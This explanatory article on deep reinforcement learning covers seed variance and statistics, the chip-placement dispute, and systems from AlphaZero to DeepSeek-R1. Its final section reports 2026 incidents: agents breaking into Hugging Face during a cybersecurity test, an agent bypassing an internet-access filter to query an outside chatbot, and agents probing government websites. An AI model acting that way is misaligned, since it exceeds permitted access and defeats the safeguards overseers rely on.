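Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by testing both algorithms on the same seeds and analysing the differences. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the required number of seeds by 1 − ρ, although sharing seeds may not help much if the two algorithms soon collect different data. Reducing σ has a larger effect because the formula squares it. In one of Verma's comparisons, training with weights stored in a 4-bit format had about a third of the spread of 16-bit training, and the number of seeds needed fell from 56 to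 about 7.

### Re-running Atari 100k

Running more seeds takes a lot of computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, at the standard 200 million frames, take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They looked for ways to draw reliable conclusions from fewer runs, using the smaller Atari 100k benchmark, where most papers had reported three or five runs per game.

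The team trained each of several agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. The study took 18,200 runs and at least 2,400 days of processor time. They then repeatedly drew small random samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

The median scores varied widely from sample to sample, and some published medians were far from those in the larger study. DER, for example, may be better than an agent called OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. The median was also biased. With five runs, SPR's expected median was about 3 percentage points higher than with 100, which is more than a third of its average lead over DrQ(ε). Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable median on this benchmark takes 50 to 100 runs.

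The median is also insensitive to most of the results. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th scores, so an agent's scores on its 12 worst games could all drop to zero without changing it. The mean counts every game, but one very high score can dominate it.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which BBF's developers later used. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 130 of the 260 scores. It uses much more of the data than the median does, so researchers can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

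They also recommend using a stratified bootstrap to report a range instead of a single number. For each game, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten real runs, allowing repeats. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the drawn scores from all the games together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range of the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. "Stratified" means that the program resamples each game separately, so every game keeps the same weight.

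This seems to conflict with the advice of Colas and colleagues, but they were comparing algorithms on a single task, where they found that a bootstrap with fewer than ten runs gave about twice as many false alarms as it should. Agarwal and colleagues also found that intervals for one game needed at least 20 to 30 runs. Pooling 26 games makes the bootstrap reliable with about ten runs per game, though with three runs per game it still understates the uncertainty.

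Some comparisons were also misleading because agents were scored or tuned differently, which more seeds wouldn't have corrected. The paper introducing the agent CURL reported its best score from ten tests during training, while other papers used the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the older DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result. Another agent, SUNRISE, was reported using the best of eight settings for each game, which explained much of its apparent lead over DER.

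Several claims on other benchmarks weakened as well:

- On the full set of Atari games, the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped strikingly, although M-IQN's developers had claimed a better median. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimiser also overlapped.
- On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to have improved on.
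- On Procgen, a run of the agent UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating a run of PLR, which it had claimed to outperform. For a number of other claimed improvements, the chance was between 50% and 70%.

A figure of 64% on Procgen means that a run of one algorithm has a 64% chance of beating a run of the other, not that the claim of improvement is 64% likely to be true. An algorithm that is reliably better by half a standard deviation wins about 64% of these comparisons. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two algorithms are equally good. SPR's lead over DER wasn't significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it.

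The large gains on Atari 100k aren't in doubt. BBF's interquartile mean is more than five times DER's, a difference far too large to be due to random seeds. Most of the doubtful claims are about differences of a few points between agents published around the same time.

### Rare failures and weak baselines

The interquartile mean is less suitable for judging reliability. If 20 runs out of 100 score zero and the rest score 800, the mean is 640, but the interquartile mean is 800, the same as if no run had failed.

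Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every simple environment they tested. In a moon-landing task, some agents flew away from the landing site and kept losing points until time ran out. In another task, a few learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Patterson and colleagues argue that discarding such runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They accept the interquartile mean for its original purpose, summarising many games when some are trivial and others nearly impossible.

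Rare failures also make the results of small experiments look more certain than they are. On a task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of them. Without those failures, the average would be too high and the confidence interval too narrow. In this example, it took about 20 runs to get accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to get an accurate average.

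Patterson and colleagues suggest tolerance intervals for showing what a user can expect from a single run. A tolerance interval covers a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, with a stated level of confidence. Its width doesn't shrink towards zero as runs accumulate, as the width of a confidence interval for the average does. Tolerance intervals take many runs to calculate without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. A researcher needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the worst to the best contains 90% of all possible runs. Agarwal and colleagues offer another way to reveal failures, which is to plot the share of runs that score above each possible value.

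Even a precise comparison can be unfair. Patterson and colleagues describe a simple Q-learning agent that appeared to beat DQN on the moon-landing task. DQN was using settings chosen for a different task, and it did much better after retuning. Researchers know their own algorithm best and spend the most time tuning it, so the bias usually favours the new method. Patterson and colleagues advise testing a rival algorithm where its developers have shown it works well, and even giving it a small advantage.

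They also doubt that ranking algorithms is very useful, since results on a few benchmarks may not apply to other problems. An experiment that explains why an algorithm fails is more likely to apply elsewhere. Someone choosing an algorithm still needs a ranking, but an explanation can help them judge whether that ranking is relevant to their task.

### Noise from testing

Some of the variation between scores comes from testing rather than training. The same trained agent can score differently each time it plays, because the game or the agent's choices are random. *Let's Play Again* (Clary and colleagues, 2019) examined this in Atari agents from OpenAI's Baselines code, and argued that papers should report the distribution of a trained agent's scores, not just an average.

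Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured the two kinds of variation separately. The agents had to find a red ball on a small grid, seeing only the squares in front of them. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network with 30 seeds each, tested them on a fixed set of maps, and repeated every test three times. If there are n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r tests per map, the variance of the average score is

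$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s\,n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s\,n_m\,n_r}$$

The first term is the variation between training runs, the second comes from different runs doing well on different maps, and the third is the randomness of testing. Running more tests reduces only the third.

Suppose the true success rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and testing adds error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The combined variance is 100 + 25 = 125. Unlimited testing would reduce it to 100, which cuts the number of runs needed by only a fifth. Testing usually takes much less compute than training, so some extra testing is worthwhile, but it can't replace extra training runs.

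The balance depends heavily on what the researcher measures. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict came from testing. To pass, an agent had to score at least 75% in two consecutive tests on 32 maps. If an agent's true success rate is close to the threshold, a difference of one or two maps can decide by luck whether it passes.

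Reveron-Fonseca also found that a statistically solid result can be misinterpreted. An LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, beat a network without memory by 25 points, which suggested that the task required memory. But an LSTM can count steps, and the step count was useful because episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank over time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the same size the step number, it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Running more seeds would not have exposed the mistake, because the original gap was real. The study covers only one small task.

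### Small tests of reasoning

Research on language-model reasoning has the same problems. Many papers report results on AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on such small tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The wording of the prompt, the sampling settings and even the hardware also affected the results.

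These seeds controlled only which answers a trained model sampled, so the figures don't include variation between training runs. Even at the lower figure of 5 points, the difference between two single test runs has a standard deviation of 7 points, larger than many of the improvements that papers claimed.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions on six mathematics benchmarks. They averaged ten runs on the three small ones (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and three runs on the larger ones (MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench). The gains from reinforcement learning were mostly modest and well below the original claims. Most models that started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, one already trained to imitate the stronger model's reasoning, showed no significant improvement, though DeepScaleR was an exception. Gains from supervised fine-tuning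 on worked solutions held up better, including on newer problems.

These results come mostly from small models that outside groups trained on limited budgets, so they don't show that reinforcement learning contributes little at the largest developers. Repeated runs of the ScaleRL recipe, described in the previous section, reached very similar performance ceilings, which suggests careful large-scale training can be fairly repeatable.

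Retraining a model can change its score as much as retesting it can. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing training data and schedules for fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and explained each rise or fall in accuracy. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had been interpreting, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

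A method for selecting the best-structured examples of reasoning did not hold up. Models trained on the selected examples scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for models trained on the same number of random examples. One accuracy effect did hold up, in a comparison between training recipes that the researchers could check across 15 separately trained models.

Three runs can show that results vary between seeds, but they can't measure precisely how much. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting the largest observed effect (6.3 points) would require about 11 seeds per arm, and an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40.

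The three-seed test covered supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so part of the problem isn't specific to learning from reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later wrote down what they expected, then applied reinforcement learning to one of the fine-tuned models. The share of answers in the wrong format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control, training with random rewards, had little effect. The advance predictions and the control make this much better evidence than a small rise in accuracy from a single run.

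Even a large test can give a different score when it is repeated. Verma tested the same version of a search agent twice with 500 questions per dataset, and its average score was 30.8% the first time and about 23.1% the second. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so something in the testing procedure had probably changed. Verma hadn't found the cause and relied only on the ranking of the versions, which was the same both times.

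### The chip-placement dispute

Google's work on chip design has led to the longest public argument over a reinforcement learning result. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature* in June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described an agent that arranges the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory, known as macros. The agent places them one at a time on a grid, and a conventional algorithm then places the much smaller logic cells. The reward is the negative of an estimated cost:

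$$\text{cost} = \text{wire length} + \lambda \times \text{congestion} + \mu \times \text{density}$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and μ set how much each counts. Engineers can calculate this cost quickly, but they learn a layout's true quality only after much slower design steps.

The team claimed that the agent produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months. The agent first trained on other chip blocks so it could adapt quickly to a new one. Google used the layouts in its own AI chips, known as TPUs. But the main comparisons involved confidential TPU designs, which outsiders couldn't test.

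The first major challenge came from another group of Google researchers, whose 2022 manuscript *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* reported that simulated annealing could outperform the agent. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve the layout, and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the manuscript, saying it didn't meet the company's standards, and stood by the *Nature* paper.

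Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then attempted an independent test, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They used the code Google had released, rebuilt the missing parts, and created public test designs. Simulated annealing usually reached a lower value of the cost function than Google's method, and commercial software and human experts often produced better final layouts. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, reviewed the evidence and reached similarly negative conclusions.

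Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They mainly objected that the San Diego team hadn't pretrained the agent on other chips, although learning from earlier designs was central to the method. They also said that the team used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on designs unlike modern chips. They pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing software.

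These are serious objections. An agent that starts from scratch with much less experience may do far worse than the one Google uses, as the earlier sections on data and pretraining suggest. But the critics had reasons for testing an agent trained from scratch. Google hadn't released a pretrained model at the time, and it had written on the page for its public code that training from scratch on one open processor design gave results comparable to or better than the paper's pretrained ones. Google's researchers also have an interest in the outcome, just as Markov does.

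*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. That same month, Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the paper. A year later, the journal ended its investigation without retracting the paper and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google named the system AlphaChip and released a pretrained model. Goldie and her co-authors say a second round of peer review ended entirely in their favour.

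Google reports that it has used AlphaChip in several generations of TPUs, and for more blocks each time. In Trillium, the sixth generation, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, with wires 6.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful within Google's design process, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats well-tuned simulated annealing or the best commercial software given the same time and computing power, which is what the critics dispute.

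The San Diego group tested Google's method again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), with pretraining, more modern test designs and a stronger version of simulated annealing. The group still found no general advantage for Google's method. The two sides also haven't agreed on how to count the computing time used for pretraining. If pretraining takes 1,000 processor-hours and helps with 100 later blocks, it adds only 10 hours per block, but someone designing a single chip has to count all 1,000. Google also has a large collection of its own designs to pretrain on, which outside researchers lack. An experiment that could settle the dispute would need modern designs open to both sides, an agent that Google's team had pretrained and tuned, and a competing method that the critics had tuned with the same amount of computing.

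## Where deep reinforcement learning has worked, and what those problems share

The chip-placement dispute is hard to settle because much of the evidence is inside one company. Other successes are easier to check, because the systems played in public matches or ran on real machines. Irpan went through the successes known in early 2018 and found five properties that make learning easier:

- The agent can collect nearly unlimited experience.
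- The designers have simplified the problem.
- The agent can learn by playing against itself.
- The reward is clean, meaning that an agent can learn from it but can't game it.
- If the reward has to be shaped, feedback comes soon and often.

He didn't consider any of them essential, but thought each one helped. Most of the systems below came later, so they are a reasonable test of his list. But we can't tell from them how often projects with the same advantages fail, since failed projects are rarely published.

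### Board games and Dota 2

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned, starting from random play and given only the rules. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so feedback comes only once per game.

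AlphaZero gets round this by searching. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a predicted result v. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. The share of simulations that try each move gives a second, usually better set of probabilities, π. Once the game ends with result z, training minimises

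$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the predicted result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. If the network gives a strong move 5% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the 5%, and the next search starts from a better guess. Every position therefore provides a lesson, even though the reward is rare. The search depends on exact rules for what follows each move, which a robot doesn't have.

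AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Using 5,000 of Google's AI chips, it generated the chess games in nine hours; a person playing ten a day would need about 12,000 years. AlphaZero then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program that examined almost 900 times as many positions per second. Each of the three games needed a separately trained network, but the networks had the same architecture. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master such different games.

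Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, seeing only part of the map. When Irpan wrote his essay, OpenAI's bot played only the opening phase, one against one, with a single character. By April 2019 its successor, OpenAI Five, had beaten the world champions 2–0 in the team game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five trained with PPO for 180 days, mostly against the latest version of itself and otherwise against older ones. OpenAI put the bot's total experience at 45,000 years of play.

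A game involves about 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI added rewards for events such as collecting resources. It also subtracted the opposing team's reward, so two copies playing each other can't both gain by gathering gold peacefully. OpenAI still simplified the problem. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the game's 117 characters, used hand-written scripts to buy items, and received game data instead of pixels.

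The team also chose to use each piece of experience only about once. In small tests early in training, using it two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. This approach, the opposite of BBF's on Atari, makes sense only when new experience is easy to generate.

In a public trial, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost to 29 teams. Berner and colleagues counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without those games the win rate is still 99.0%.

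Much of the computation went into finding out how to train the agent. The game and the network kept changing, and the team transferred the old weights to a new version more than twenty times. Training a second agent from scratch with the final settings took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and that agent beat the original in over 98% of games.

### Racing cars and drones

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, had much less experience than OpenAI Five because its game ran in real time on PlayStation consoles. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) reports that Sophy was faster than 95% of the human drivers in the study's data within a day or two. It then trained for at least nine more days, accumulating over 45,000 hours of driving, or about five years.

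Sophy's reward combined progress along the track with penalties for faults such as hitting walls and causing collisions. It practised against earlier agents and the game's built-in drivers. A team of top human drivers beat a team of Sophy agents 86–70 in July 2021. The researchers then improved the training, and Sophy won the rematch 104–52 in October.

A drone is harder because the race takes place outside the simulator. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built Swift, which flew against three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Swift trained with PPO for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The main part of its reward at each step was

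$$\lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where d is the distance to the next gate. Like the potential-based shaping described earlier, this pays nothing for circling. Other terms rewarded keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and a crash cost 5 points. Each practice flight began at a random gate, so the agent could learn the last turn before it could fly the rest of the course.

The first policy flew the real drone with help from an external tracking system. The team recorded about 50 seconds of flight, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator. Swift then trained for another 20 million steps. A separate vision system located the gates, so the policy did not have to learn from images.

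Swift trained without self-play and had no data on its opponent's position. Four of its ten losses came from colliding with the other drone and four from hitting a gate. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for the human pilots, although their cameras refreshed four times as often. It was not trained to continue after a crash or to fly in different lighting, both of which the pilots could do.

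### Robots and fusion reactors

In 2018, Irpan pointed out that Boston Dynamics' robots, which many people assumed used reinforcement learning, relied on classical control. In 2024, the company described a new version of its four-legged robot Spot in which a learned policy adjusts the existing controller.

Fast simulators are much of the reason deep reinforcement learning has worked for walking robots. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) trained 4,096 simulated copies of a four-legged robot at once on one graphics processor, so each simulated minute provided nearly three days of practice. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in twenty, and it then worked on a real robot. The reward had many shaped terms, and each copy moved to harder ground only when it could handle its current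 terrain.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Their simulator was slow, so they ran 5,000 copies for one to three days and used an off-policy algorithm that needs less data than PPO.

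The reward scored each objective, such as the plasma's shape and current, between 0 and 1, and combined the scores so that the worst one usually counted most. Episodes ended with a large penalty if the policy broke a safety limit. They ended the same way if it entered conditions where the simulator was known to be inaccurate, which kept the policy from relying on the simulator's errors. A conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a fixed time.

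On the real machine, the policy kept the plasma's boundary within about 0.75 centimetres of its target on average, inside the goal of 2 centimetres. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues say existing methods could probably do this too, but only with a great deal of engineering, so the advantage they demonstrate is mostly in design effort. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) have since applied the approach to another problem in plasma control in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*.

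### Language models

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made training with checkable rewards widely known in January 2025. The project's first stage, R1-Zero, applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO to a pretrained model. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it expected the language model to exploit them.

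DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, according to the *Nature* version of its paper, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million answers, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to produce R1.

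The model received feedback only once per answer, often after thousands of tokens, and had no opponent that gradually got harder to beat. Pretraining made up for this by giving the model some correct answers to learn from at the start.

By 2026 the results were far stronger. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, although Epoch AI has since corrected many of the problems. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining or longer reasoning.

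### Which conditions the successes met

| System | Cheap, plentiful experience | Simplified problem | Self-play | Clean reward | Frequent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Swift | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Walking robots | Yes | At first | No | No | Yes |
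| Tokamak control | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | No |

Plentiful experience is the condition these problems share most consistently. Even the two projects marked "partly" could run many consoles or simulators at once. Self-play helps in competitive games, but it wasn't useful for most of the other systems.

No system in the table has both a clean reward and frequent feedback. Designers who wanted frequent feedback had to shape the reward, and most of them had expert knowledge of the task. AlphaZero and R1-Zero kept a simple reward for the final result, but AlphaZero also had guidance from search, and R1-Zero had guidance from pretraining. A project with a rare reward and neither search nor pretraining would face the combination-lock problem.

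Irpan's own case study, neural architecture search, had both properties. An agent designs a neural network and receives the network's accuracy as the reward. Accuracy is the actual goal, and even a one-point improvement changes the reward. The agent needed only about 12,800 attempts, each of which required training a whole network. But conditions that help reinforcement learning can also help simpler methods. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a successor to that method that needs less computation.

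### Planning with the simulator

Irpan's rule of thumb was that methods designed for a particular problem nearly always work faster and better than reinforcement learning. One of his examples is a 2012 system by Tassa and colleagues that used trajectory optimisation to move simulated robots. It starts with a planned sequence of actions, simulates the result, and adjusts the actions to improve it. Like TD-MPC2, it keeps replanning as it acts, but it plans with the simulator instead of a learned model. It ran in close to real time on 2012 hardware and needed no training, unlike DeepMind's running and jumping agents.

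Tree search also beat DQN on Atari when it could use the emulator to look ahead. These comparisons favour planning because DQN can't look ahead, but that doesn't matter to someone who has a simulator and just wants a good result.

One reason to train a policy is that training does the slow computation in advance, so the policy can act quickly. The tokamak's control system allowed only 50 millionths of a second for each decision, enough time to run a small network but not a detailed simulation.

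A policy can also learn to cope with errors that a precomputed plan ignores. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a controller that follows a precomputed fastest route. In a simulation with simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, this controller flew the fastest lap. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, it couldn't complete a single lap. Giving it the same noise model as Swift helped, but only Swift finished reliably. A reinforcement learning policy trained without the real flight data also failed, so training on the measured errors mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

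### Random search and linear policies

Some benchmark tasks don't need a deep network. In *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht used policies that multiply the observations by a table of weights M. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 observations and 6 actions, that is 102 numbers. Their method changes the table in N random directions δ, tries each change and its opposite, and compares the returns R:

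$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[R(M+\nu\delta_k) - R(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k$$

Here ν is the size of the change, α is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the returns. If a change gives a return of 120 and its opposite gives 100, the table moves in the direction of the change.

This method matched the sample efficiency of leading deep methods on the MuJoCo tasks, with at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them. Results still varied widely between seeds, even without a neural network. Tessler considers this family of methods underrated, partly because it improves the total reward directly instead of a discounted version.

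Rajeswaran and colleagues had reported in 2017 that linear policies trained with a natural policy gradient could also solve these tasks. Policies trained the usual way failed when something pushed the robot off its normal path, but starting training episodes in more varied positions made them more robust. Both studies suggest that a high MuJoCo score is weak evidence for the value of deep networks. This conclusion doesn't apply to Go or to learning from images, where a linear policy has little chance of working.

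### A language model that writes the policy

*When are LLM's sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) tested a newer alternative called PromptPO. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives a description of the observations and actions and the program that calculates the reward. It then writes ten policies as Python code. Each policy runs in the environment, and the model receives the results of the best one before it writes more.

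In 15 of 19 environments, PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning algorithm tested. That includes two environments that neither method solved, so 13 is a fairer count. In 11 environments, PromptPO needed less than a tenth as much experience.

It did worse on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, where the policy must set the force at each joint. It did well with a simulated robot arm whose actions move the gripper directly. For both kinds of robot, it wrote proportional controllers, simple programs that push harder the further something is from its target.

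The most informative tests used new, randomly generated grid worlds. The model had no information about which cells were walls, which were traps and which sent the agent back to the start. It wrote programs that estimated the effect of each cell from experience and then planned a route. PromptPO failed in two worlds, where the agent had to visit two special cells in the right order before the goal gave a reward. It succeeded there only when the researchers explained this rule in the prompt, so it hasn't removed the difficulty of exploration.

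Each result is an average over only three seeds, and the comparison gives PromptPO several advantages. It can read the reward program, while an ordinary agent receives only numbers, and its pretraining is left out of the experience count. It had also memorized the layout of a standard maze from public documentation, so the researchers had to design a new one. But a practitioner can use all these advantages, and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill reasonably recommend trying such a method first when the observations and actions are easy to describe in words.

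### Solved or avoided?

In most of these projects, the engineers avoided the problems in Irpan's essay more than they solved them. Simulation made it practical to collect the data that training needed, but didn't reduce the amount much. The human pilots who raced against Swift had a week to practise on the track, which is far less flying than the 100 million steps Swift trained for in simulation.

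Overfitting mattered less because the engineers knew where each policy would be used. Swift raced on its training track, and the tokamak team trained a new policy for each kind of experiment. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but the policy may be useless on a different track or machine.

Moving from simulation to hardware is a more genuine advance. Real motors and sensors never behave exactly as they do in the simulator, but the policies still worked because engineers had measured the differences or varied the simulation to cover them. These methods should work on other machines if someone can build a good enough simulator.

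Sony AI (2025) presents Sophy as proof that reinforcement learning can work in a real product, but says that instability, brittleness and slow training remain unsolved. One researcher recalls that the first time he trained a robot outside simulation, it hit a table and snapped a tendon, and the repairs took four months.

His story suggests that failure during training must do little harm, a condition missing from Irpan's list. Games and simulators meet it easily, but language-model agents may not, because they practise with software tools that can sometimes reach real computers.

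### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

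The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that OpenAI had stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation involving tools for its most capable models.

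The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Cutting agents off from the internet would make their mistakes less dangerous, but they would then need a realistic substitute to practise on. Simulating websites, software and the people who use them is probably much harder than simulating a drone.
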